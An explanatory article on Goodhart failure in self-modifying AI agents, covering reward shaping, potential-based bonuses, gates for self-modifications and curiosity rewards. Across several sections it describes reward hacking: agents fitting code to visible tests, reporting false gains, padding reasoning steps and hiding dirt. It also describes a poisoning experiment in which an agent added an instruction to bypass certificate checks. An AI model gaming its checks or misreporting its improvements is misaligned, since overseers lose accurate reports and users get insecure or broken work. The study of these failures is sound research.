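# Goodhart failure when agents are rewarded for improving themselves: reward shaping and the verification of self-modifications

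## What is rewarded, what is wanted, and what a self-modification is

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change its own prompts, tools, code, memory or model weights and then keep running with the changes. Most such systems today consist of a large language model and the software around it. Engineers hope these systems will get better at some job, such as writing software, with little or no human help. A change can do nothing or do harm, so the system needs a signal that separates good changes from bad ones. In practice the signal is a number, such as a test score, a grade from another model, or a bonus for each improvement. The designers want the number to rise only when the agent has become better at its job. Usually it can rise in other ways too, and a process that searches for higher numbers will sometimes find those ways first.

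Two older fields bear on the problem. Reinforcement learning provides the theory of training by reward, and economics provides Goodhart's law, an observation about targets.

### Reward, policy and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions to take from the *rewards* it receives. At each step, the agent is in some *state*, chooses an *action*, gets a single number as its reward, and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

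A delivery robot works in an office corridor. Someone one door to its left is waiting for a letter, and someone three doors to its right is waiting for a parcel. Delivering the letter earns 2 points, and delivering the parcel earns 10. Steps earn nothing, and either delivery ends the shift. The state is the robot's position, the actions are a step left and a step right, and the two policies to compare are "go left" and "keep going right".

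To compare them, one adds up the rewards, counting later ones for less. The sum is the *return*,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0, r_1, r_2$ are the rewards in order and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going right brings $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$ and going left brings 2, so the parcel wins. With $\gamma = 0.4$ the parcel is worth only $0.16 \times 10 = 1.6$ and the letter wins. A smaller discount factor tilts the agent towards immediate rewards, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, and a larger one gives the future more weight. The aim of learning, in the formulation of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), is the policy with the highest expected return, "expected" because the same action may turn out differently on different occasions.

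Suppose the robot can also throw the parcel down the corridor, and a sensor on the doormat registers a parcel however it got there. A throw then earns 10 points on the first step, for a return of 10, compared with 8.1 for carrying the parcel. A good learning algorithm will settle on throwing. The designers wanted an intact parcel, but the reward doesn't depend on the parcel's condition.

Sutton and Barto give the standard advice in their teaching slides for *Reinforcement Learning*: a goal should specify what one wants to achieve, not how to achieve it. The doormat reward follows this advice and still goes wrong, because it specifies the "what" badly. Sutton and Barto also treat the computation of reward as part of the agent's environment, because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. That assumption is reasonable for the doormat robot but much less safe for an agent with write access to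 the folder that holds its own test.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997) that around 1970 the Bank of England, where he was an economist, asked him whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. He and his colleagues found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank took this as an argument for dropping its direct controls on credit and relying on interest rates alone, since they appeared to move the demand for money reliably.

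The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the relationship implied, and it broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the change of regime, because banks that were now free to compete offered much better interest on deposits, and the old data included no period when they had done so. He also noticed that such relationships became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and that the breakdown was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain the relationship for the narrower measure, which the Bank had not chosen, stayed stable. In a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he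 wrote that when a government relies on an observed regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse".

Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, widened the remark to "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’*, gave it the form most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

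These versions are catchier and broader than the original. Goodhart's evidence came from a handful of countries over a few turbulent years, and his own case had a rival explanation. The law is too strong as a universal statement, since many targets remain useful. How much a measure degrades depends on how hard people optimize for it and by what mechanism, and writers on AI have since distinguished four such mechanisms. The original episode does show that a measure can fail without anyone cheating. The relationship was real while the Bank only observed it, and the banks that undid it were competing for business.

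For any version $a$ of an agent, let $U(a)$ be how good that version is by the designers' standards, whether or not anyone can measure it. Let $V(a)$ be its score on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for $U$. The *true benefit* of replacing $a$ with $b$ is $U(b) - U(a)$, and the measured gain is $V(b) - V(a)$. A *Goodhart failure* occurs when optimising $V$ raises $V$ while $U$ stalls or falls.

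*Reward hacking* is behaviour, such as throwing the parcel, that earns a high proxy reward without achieving the reward's purpose. It is one of several causes of Goodhart failure. For example, if an engineer gives twenty equally good versions a short, noisy exam and keeps the top scorer, $V$ rises and $U$ does not change, even though none of the versions hacked the reward.

### What an agent can change, and how a change gets in

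In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$. Here $\theta$ is the weights of the underlying model, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\Sigma$ is the *scaffold*, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that surround the model and turn its text into actions. They count only lasting changes to this pair as self-improvement, which excludes a plan or working note that the agent discards at the end of a task.

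Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference between a temporary adjustment and a lasting change in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. A reminder to run the tests before one particular submission is a temporary adjustment, but the same instruction saved in the agent's standing prompt changes all its later work. A *self-modification* is a lasting change, for better or worse, that an agent makes to its own code, prompts, tools, memory, weights or training procedure.

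Examples of most of these exist, and Pu and colleagues review the following.

| What changes | System or study | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | GEPA | The system edits a prompt that its tasks share |
| Memory | ReasoningBank | The agent stores what it has learned and retrieves the entries that fit a new query |
| Tools | Agent Plasticity | Agents playing games such as chess and NetHack pass on tools, skills and notes from round to round, with fixed weights |
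| Code | SICA | A coding agent edits its own code, and the revised agent writes the next edit |
| Weights | MASS | The system alternates between searching for better workflows and fine-tuning its model |
| Training procedure | Evo² (a near case) | Training updates the model that proposes edits to the scaffold |

The rows overlap because what matters is the job a component does. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system, evolves both the prompts it uses to solve tasks and the prompts it uses to rewrite them. Everything it changes is text, but some of that text determines how it makes later changes.

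Some self-modification is ordinary reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues point out that when an agent's experience updates its weights, the process matches standard policy optimisation. Changes to the scaffold don't fit that description, because a new tool or a reorganised memory alters which actions are available and what the agent observes. In the corridor example, the equivalent would be a robot that fits itself with a longer arm.

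Every self-modification happens through a loop. Pu and colleagues divide the loop into four stages, and their running example is a coding agent that keeps submitting patches (proposed corrections to a program) without testing them.

1. Diagnosis. The *incumbent*, the present version of the agent, goes through its records and test outcomes and identifies the habit.
2. Proposal. It writes a *candidate*, a changed version of itself. Here the candidate has one extra line in its standing prompt: run the tests before you submit.
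3. Evaluation. A *gate*, the procedure that accepts or rejects candidates, tries the new version on held-out coding tasks, meaning tasks that the agent has not seen and whose results do not guide its changes.
4. Implementation. If the candidate passes, it replaces the incumbent and makes the next proposal. If it fails, the incumbent stays.

A gate can be a test suite, a statistical rule, another model acting as judge or a human reviewer. In the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, the gate requires a proof that the change will raise expected future reward. Designers want a gate to accept $b$ exactly when $U(b) > U(a)$. A score-based gate accepts $b$ when $V(b) > V(a)$, perhaps with a margin for noise. It makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts $b$ even though $U(b) \le U(a)$.

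In deeper variants of the example, the agent revises the rule that selects its training examples, or the procedure that produces such rules. Neither edit has an immediate visible effect, so the gate has to run a trial round of training, or several trial rounds of improvement, and evaluate the resulting versions. It also becomes less obvious what $U$ should be. It could be an immediate gain, a gain that survives later updates, or a greater capacity to produce good updates, and Pu and colleagues ask for different evidence for each. To show that a revised improvement procedure is better, one has to start the old and new procedures from the same agent, give them equal resources and compare what they produce. Designers need to decide which of these gains they want before they can say what their score is a proxy for.

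### Results, demonstrations and claims

A reward for self-improvement can depend on a result in the world, a demonstration on a test, or a claim. For the coding agent, the result is software that works for its users, and the demonstration is a higher score at the gate. The claim is a statement that the change helps, such as "patches are now tested before submission; failures are down" in the agent's own report.

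Suppose the incumbent's patches work for users 60% of the time, and it solves 60 of the gate's 100 tasks. It then adds the line about running the tests. The invented figures below show four possible outcomes.

| After the edit | Patches that work for users | Score at the gate | The agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tests its patches and repairs them | 70 | 70 | "failures are down" |
| The agent ignores the new line | 60 | 60 | "failures are down" |
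| The agent fits its code to the tests it can see | 60 | 75 | "failures are down" |
| Testing takes time, and the gate has a time limit | 70 | 55 | "failures are down" |

An agent rewarded for the claim gets the reward in every row, and it can do so by writing the sentence without editing anything. An agent rewarded for the demonstration gets the most when its code merely fits the visible tests, and gets nothing for the real improvement in the last row. Only a reward for the result is given in both cases where users are better off and in no others.

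Failures like those in the table have been observed in real systems. Pu and colleagues survey work which found that agents can write useful changes to themselves but gain little because they then fail to invoke or follow them. Other work in the survey found that tests an agent writes for itself can reward behaviour that fails in deployment, and that model-written code reviews can grow more favourable while the code gets worse.

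People reward agents for things other than results mostly because results are slow and hard to attribute. Users may take months to run into a bug, and by then the agent has changed many more times. A test can be finished the same afternoon and repeated the next day. Results also become a proxy once someone counts them. A patch can work for its users and still leave a security hole that nobody has noticed, so the count of working patches is still a $V$, though a better one than the gate score.

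### Why one wrong acceptance spreads

Wrongly accepting a bad change can do more harm in a loop than in a single decision, because the change becomes part of the next incumbent, which writes later candidates and sets the standard for judging them.

The agent that fits its code to the visible tests now scores 75, though only 60 in 100 of its patches work for users. A later candidate stops doing this and raises the share of working patches to 68 in 100, with a test score of 68 as well. Because the gate uses the inflated 75 as its threshold, it rejects this candidate and keeps the fault it should have caught. It accepts a candidate that fits its code even more closely to the tests and scores 80.

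The fault also gets into the agent's training data. When an agent trains on its own experience, its behaviour shapes the data that determine its future weights, as Ren and colleagues describe. Solutions that passed by a trick become examples to imitate. A habit that began as one line of a prompt may then be trained into the weights, where changes are usually harder to reverse than in a scaffold.

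Pu and colleagues report an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno tested Hyperagents, a system where one agent, the meta-agent, edits its own editing procedure and a second agent that does the tasks. Roesner and Kohno poisoned the system's benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates. Programs normally reject such certificates because no outside authority has vouched for the server. The meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to bypass the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless held-out tasks unrelated to the poisoning.

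In this experiment, further rounds on a clean benchmark did not remove the fault, although each round was another chance to undo it. A likely reason is that the benchmark gave no points for checking certificates, so removing the bad instruction would not have raised a candidate's score. Developers who keep old versions can still go back to them.

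## Bonuses added to a task reward: how they fail and when they are safe

When a benchmark gives no points for something that matters, such as the certificate checks in the Hyperagents experiment, the natural response is to add some. Reinforcement learning researchers have been adding bonuses to task rewards since the 1990s. They know a good deal about how these bonuses fail, and they have found one kind that does not change which behaviour is best.

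### Sparse rewards and the circling bicycle

Designers add bonuses mostly because the task reward is *sparse*, meaning it arrives too rarely for an agent to learn much from it. In DoorKey, a grid puzzle, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, but it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on this reward alone for 3,000 attempts. The agents ended up solving the puzzle 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid but only 2.3% of the time on an 8×8 grid, where an agent that starts by moving at random hardly ever completes the whole sequence.

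A *shaping bonus* is a reward added to the task reward to guide learning, such as 0.2 points for picking up a key. It gives the agent something to learn from long before it first reaches the goal.

The standard warning about such bonuses comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted a simulated rider to balance on a bicycle and steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus whenever it headed for the goal, and heading the other way carried no penalty. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus on one side of each circle and losing nothing on the other. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote the passage in which Randløv and Alstrøm concede that their reward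 function rewarded this behaviour.

About twenty years later, researchers with newer algorithms trained a single agent to balance and steer without any shaping, so the need for a bonus depends partly on the learning algorithm. The failure is common. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe several other cases in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. A soccer robot that earned points for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Another agent that earned a bonus for visiting places where it could not predict what would happen next ended up staying in front of a screen that flashed random images.

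### The loop in numbers

A simple corridor is enough to reproduce the bicycle's circling. The goal is three steps to the right of the start and gives a reward of 1. Each step toward the goal earns a bonus of 0.1, and a step away carries no penalty. The discount factor is 0.99.

An agent that walks straight to the goal collects three bonuses, worth 0.30 after discounting, and the goal reward, worth $0.99^2 = 0.98$. Its return is 1.28. An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects a bonus on every second step:

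$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.03$$

The second agent earns about four times as much without ever finishing. Looping is still the better choice when the agent is next to the goal, because one more step to reach it earns 1.1, while stepping back and resuming the loop is worth 4.97.

The designer can shrink the bonus. In this corridor the agent finishes if the bonus is below about 0.0205. With a discount factor of 0.999, the limit drops to about 0.002. The designer has to find the limit again for each task, and a bonus that small may no longer help much with learning. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues make the same criticism of the common practice of reducing a bonus until the bad behaviour stops. They say this can make the bonus less useful and in general guarantees nothing.

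Penalizing each step does not fix the problem either. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, every step has a penalty of 1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and each step toward the goal gives an extra 3. A step toward the goal followed by a step back still gives a net reward of 1, so an agent that does not discount future rewards can accumulate unlimited reward by repeating the two steps.

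The more promising repair is to subtract as much reward for a step back as the bonus adds for a step forward. This is nearly right, and Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the exact version.

### Potential-based shaping

A *potential* $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. It might be an estimate of how close the state is to success. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add the bonus

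$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ without changing which policies are optimal. Every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and the reverse holds too. The designer may choose any bounded $\Phi$, including a foolish one, and needs no knowledge of how the task works.

The proof adds up the bonuses along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, discounting each as the return does. The first three are

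$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big].$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. This cancelling of intermediate terms is called *telescoping*. After $N$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

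If the task never ends, $\gamma^N$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. The bonuses then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, and adding the same constant to every policy's return cannot change how the policies rank. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal, by the same margin.

In the corridor, let the potential be $-0.1$ times the distance to the goal, so that it runs from $-0.3$ at the start to 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns a bonus of $0.99 \times (-0.2) + 0.3 = 0.102$. Stepping back to the start earns $0.99 \times (-0.3) + 0.2 = -0.097$. The discounted bonuses sum to 0.30 on either path.

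| Behaviour | Goal reward | Total with 0.1 per step nearer | Total with the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 5.03 | 0.30 |

If a designer leaves the factor $\gamma$ out of the formula and uses the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as the bonus, the agent receives an extra $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ on every step. Where the potential is positive, this slightly rewards the agent for lingering in promising states.

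Ng and colleagues also describe this form as necessary if the bonus has to be safe in every task with the same states and actions, whatever the dynamics and rewards. A bonus of another form can still be harmless in a given task, like the bonus of 0.02 in the corridor, where the agent still goes to the goal. But if a bonus does not have this form, there are two routes from some state to the same resting place, one direct and one through another state, whose bonuses add up to different totals. Someone can then write a task that offers exactly these two routes, with a true reward that is higher on the route with the smaller bonus by half the difference between the totals. The larger bonus on the other route outweighs this advantage, so the agent learns the worse route.

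A designer who knows the task has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a 2022 extension, characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task.

### Episodes that end

The cancelling argument depends on the leftover term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ vanishing. Ng and colleagues considered tasks that never end or that end in one fixed state. Many practical tasks end at a time limit or in any of several states, and then the term remains. The agent can influence this term because it can influence where and when the episode ends.

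*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) tests four potentials on a small task. Two steps forward end the task and earn 1, while staying earns $-0.1$ and returns the agent to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing is worth 0.9 before shaping. Finishing remained the best policy under all four potentials. With a potential of 1 in every state, its value fell to 0.71, whereas a shift of $-\Phi(s_0)$ alone would have lowered it to $-0.1$. The difference is the leftover term, the discounted potential of the final state, which is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$.

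Other potentials do change the best policy in this task. Let $\Phi$ be $-3$ in every state, including the final one. Each step then earns a bonus of $0.9 \times (-3) + 3 = 0.3$. Finishing takes two steps and is worth $0.9 + 0.57 = 1.47$. Staying at the start forever earns a net 0.2 per step, which is worth 2.0. The agent therefore does better by never finishing, even though the potential is the same in every state and so contains no information.

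Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Grześ (2017) with the repair, which is to set the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. In the example, finishing is then worth 3.9 and staying is still worth 2.0. The repair also works when episodes have different lengths.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues then derive a more general condition, which allows the leftover term to vary as long as the expected sum of the two end terms does not depend on the agent's choice of action. They use this condition to convert novelty bonuses, which normally are not potential-based. In DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, the conversion kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. The conversion requires that the bonus not depend on the agent's future actions, which excludes most bonuses for keeping one's options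 open.

### Changing potentials and advice about actions

Designers often want to revise a potential as they learn more. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential can change from one time step to the next without altering the optimal policies, as both papers by Forbes and colleagues recount. The bonuses still cancel as long as the amount added when the agent enters a state equals, apart from the discount, the amount subtracted when it leaves. If the designer changes the potential between those two moments, the difference stays in the agent's total reward.

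A potential can also change between rounds of training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant $\eta$, as the potential. The paper proves convergence for a simple learner that stores its values in a table, when $\eta$ is between $-1$ and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. For a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In experiments on 40 Atari games, the method sped up learning and gave the best overall results with $\eta$ near 2, which is outside the proven range for any discount factor. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why that value was safe.

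Advice about actions causes a subtler problem. A person may find it easier to say "go right or down" than to give a number for every state. A potential $\Phi(s,a)$ that depends on both state and action can express such advice. When the shaping terms cancel, they leave $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions in the same state. Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, and their potentials are 0.5 and 0. After shaping they appear to be worth 0.5 and 0.9, so the agent picks the worse one. Wiewiora and co-workers introduced such potentials in 2003 and therefore required the agent to add the potential back before choosing.

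In 2015, Harutyunyan and co-workers proposed a method to avoid this step. It takes any advice in the form of a reward and learns a matching potential while the agent learns the task. They argued that if the potential starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this argument fails. The potential at the current time remains after the other terms cancel, and by then the method has moved it away from zero.

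The earlier experiments missed the error because they did not test whether the advice could change the optimal policy. When Behboudian and colleagues repeated them on a 20×20 grid and a pole-balancing task, good advice did speed up learning. After they corrected the method, it preserved the optimal policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative nudges the agent towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the nudge to zero. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues object that this preserves the optimal policy by removing the bonus for part of the training, so the designer must still decide how long to keep the bonus.

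### Slow learning and faulty task rewards

The theorem is about the best possible policy, but a bad potential can leave a real agent far from that policy when training stops. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one without the bonus whose Q-values start at the potential.

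A bonus of this form is therefore a first guess at the value of each state. If the potential in the corridor rose with distance from the goal, the agent would start out favoring the wrong end and would have to unlearn that. On an 8×8 DoorKey grid, 3,000 attempts might not be enough to unlearn a bad guess. The ideal first guess is the true value of every state under the best policy, as Ng and colleagues suggested, but a designer who had those values would already have solved the task.

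The theorem also takes the task reward as given, so if that reward is a poor proxy, a safe bonus helps the agent find the policy that is best for the proxy. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a demonstration in which a cleaning robot works on a 5×5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and both raise the count equally.

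Osei added a potential-based bonus that guided the robot to the nearest dirt and, once it was carrying some, to the bin. After 500 training episodes, the robot used the rug twice, delivered no dirt, and scored 23 on the sensor. The sensor reward gave it little incentive to deliver dirt instead. In a separate check over 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that only covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and an honest policy averaged 23.9.

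The robot delivered two of the four pieces and left the rug alone when training included a penalty for covering dirt or leaving it undelivered, along with demonstrations of honest cleaning. This result comes from a single layout, and Osei knew both tricks in advance and could write a penalty for each. Designers of self-modifying agents seldom know in advance which tricks they need to penalize.

### Rewards for each step of reasoning

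A language model trained on mathematics problems often gets a sparse reward. A long chain of reasoning earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To give more guidance, developers can add to this reward a grade for each step, produced by a second model called a *process reward model*.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, and each step that the grader considers correct earns another 0.1. A right answer reached in five correct steps earns 1.5. Adding thirty lines that restate known facts raises the total to 4.5. A wrong answer with thirty-five correct lines, most of which add nothing, earns 3.5, more than twice as much as the short, right answer. The model collects reward for these extra lines just as the agent in the corridor collects it for stepping back and forth, even though the grader has judged every line correctly.

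Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that models obtained high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Adding a learned reward could make the models worse at solving the problems than training on the final answer alone. Gao and colleagues addressed this by capping the total reward that a chain of steps can earn.

A potential function deals with the padding more directly. Let $\Phi$ be the grader's estimate of the chance that the solution so far will lead to the right answer, and let each step's bonus be the change in $\Phi$. An idle line that leaves the estimate at 0.4 gets a bonus of 0, and an error that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1 gets a bonus of −0.3. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to the final estimate minus the first.

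If the developer keeps the grader's final estimate in the total bonus, the model can earn up to 1 minus the first estimate by making a wrong solution look convincing. If the developer sets the final potential to zero, as Grześ prescribed, every solution to the same problem gets the same total bonus, so only the check of the final answer makes their rewards differ. Grading errors can still slow training.

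Hounwanou and colleagues aim for this kind of guarantee in a system where a language model guides a separate learning agent. The model breaks a task into subgoals, such as "pick up the key" and then "open the door", and scores the agent's progress on the current one between 0 and 1. The potential is this score times a constant. They claim that even badly wrong scores cannot change the optimal policy.

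The claim has a problem whenever the subgoal changes. When the agent picks up the key, the algorithm adds the score for the old subgoal, say 1, to the agent's reward. On the next step it subtracts the score for the new subgoal, say 0.1. Apart from discounting, the agent keeps the remaining 0.9. The proof assumes that the terms cancel here too, and the check on the three-state task could not detect the error because it used a fixed potential for each state. The system also replans at intervals and after failures, so an agent might collect this extra reward repeatedly. The terms would cancel if the first term of the bonus used the new subgoal, giving $\gamma\Phi(s', g') - \Phi(s, g)$.

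Spurious subgoal changes are a realistic worry. On 20 grid tasks, the planner, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, covered on average 54.8% of the subgoals in hand-written plans and added 5.3 subgoals per plan that matched none of them. Hounwanou and colleagues leave open whether their system learns faster than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Bonuses written by language models

A language model can also write the bonus as code. Two systems from 2024, Eureka and Text2Reward, produced useful reward functions this way. To study how such functions fail, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a puzzle, had it write a bonus function in Python, and trained a new agent with it.

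The model's first bonus could be worse than none. In LavaGap, where the agent must cross a strip of lava through a gap, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without a bonus and 38.2% of the time with the first bonus. Results within each group varied by around 20 percentage points from run to run, so the size of the drop is uncertain. On the 5×5 DoorKey grid, the first bonus reduced success from 99.8% to 85.3%.

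Wang and colleagues found two main faults in the code. One was *reward flooding*, in which the agent accumulates bonuses without completing the task, as with the bicycle. The other was a misunderstanding of the puzzle's interface, which made the bonus respond to the wrong thing. Less often, the bonus was too weak to matter. The functions did not have to take the potential-based form, so the theorem gave no protection. Even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which route is best.

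They then let the language model revise its code up to three times. After a short trial run, a program compared the agent's total reward with its success rate. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about flooding. The language model received the warning, the figures and its previous code, and wrote a new version.

With these revisions, success on the 8×8 DoorKey grid rose to 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without a bonus. In KeyCorridor, another key-finding puzzle, success rose from 31.2% with the first version of the bonus to 86.7%, with large differences between runs. In LavaGap, agents with the revised bonus succeeded 54.4% of the time, still less often than agents with no bonus.

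The warnings probably account for only part of the gain. A general list of typical faults in the prompt, without any diagnosis of the code at hand, recovered much of it. Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, in which the first attempt and the revision started from the same full instructions. Across three language models and two puzzles, none of the six differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. A control that also used four calls to the language model and the same amount of training did about as well.

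This may be because the quality of the first draft depends on luck. On the 8×8 DoorKey grid, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across the bonus functions that the model wrote, but only 0.3 points across training runs. Success depended mostly on which function the model wrote, so trying several and discarding the failures helps a lot.

Discarding failures requires a measure of success that is separate from the bonus. The grid puzzles have one, because the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't. Simulated running and hopping have no such yes-or-no measure. In those tasks, the original diagnostic raised false alarms and made the feedback to the language model steadily worse. Replacing it with one that followed the trend in the agent's return removed one source of false alarms but did not reliably improve the running and hopping.

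## Paying an agent for measured progress

A shaping bonus rewards an agent for reaching a promising state. A designer can also reward an agent only for improving, regardless of how good it already is. This seems to suit a self-modifying agent, since the designer wants it to improve. The idea comes from research on artificial curiosity, though its earliest version rewarded the wrong thing.

### From prediction error to compression progress

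In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an agent a predictor that guessed what the agent would sense next. The agent earned a reward in proportion to the predictor's error, which was meant to draw it towards things it did not yet understand. Schmidhuber explains in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that this design assumed the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. But a predictor cannot learn to predict pure noise. It will be wrong about fair coin tosses half the time however long it trains, so the agent keeps earning the reward. A similar bonus kept another agent in front of a screen of random images for the same reason.

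In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for its predictor's improvement instead of for its errors. Noise keeps causing errors, but over time it hardly changes the predictor, so the agent soon stops earning reward from it.

He later restated the idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has observed, and a compressor looks for regularities that let it record this history in fewer bits. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent earns the number of bits saved:

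$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Here $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs to encode the history $h$. If learning a new pattern reduces this number from 1,000 to 800, the agent receives a reward of 200. Schmidhuber requires the old and new compressors to be tested on the same history, since otherwise the agent could get a reward by moving on to easier data. An agent in a dark room soon stops getting rewards because its history is already compressed as far as possible, and an agent watching white noise gets none because its history can't be compressed.

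But the history keeps growing, so the agent's lifetime reward is the total number of bits needed to encode each observation when it arrived, minus the number needed to encode the whole history at the end. The agent therefore does best with data that look random at first and later turn out to be regular. Scientific discoveries fit this description. Schmidhuber's example is the law of gravity, which compresses many observations of falling objects.

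An agent paid for compression progress can also earn reward from puzzles it sets for itself. In a well-known objection, the agent builds a device that encrypts a million zeros with a secret key, displays the result, and then reveals the key. The compressor can now describe in a few hundred bits what previously took a million. The agent has learned nothing useful, and it can repeat this with a new key. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, makes the general point that some things count as interesting when interestingness is defined as compression progress, yet don't interest humans.

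Schmidhuber's proposal assumes that a better explanation of the past helps with later tasks, and he explicitly ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm. Researchers are still developing the idea, for example in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026).

### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber also used progress to decide which self-modifications an agent should keep. Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to read its output and remove unproductive rules. Schmidhuber's *success-story algorithm* automates this by tracking the agent's reward over time. According to a one-page summary, *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011), the agent is prepared to undo any self-modification "provided the reward per time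 since then has not increased".

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gives the fullest account. Before each change, the agent saves the parts it is about to alter. It also keeps a list of checkpoints, each with the time and the total reward so far. At an evaluation, it compares its reward rate since the latest checkpoint with its rate since the checkpoint before that. If the more recent rate is not higher, the agent restores the saved parts, deletes the latest checkpoint and repeats the comparison with the remaining checkpoints.

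Suppose an agent earns 50 points in its first 100 hours and then makes change A. It earns 70 points in the next 100 hours, makes change B, and earns 60 in the 100 hours after that.

| Counting from | Points | Hours | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change B | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Change A | 130 | 200 | 0.65 |
| The start | 180 | 300 | 0.60 |

The agent undoes B because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A, and it keeps A because the rate since A is higher than the rate since the start. The rate since A includes the hours when B was in effect, because an early change may help by preparing for later ones. Time spent learning and testing also counts, so a change has to bring enough benefit to make up for the time it takes.

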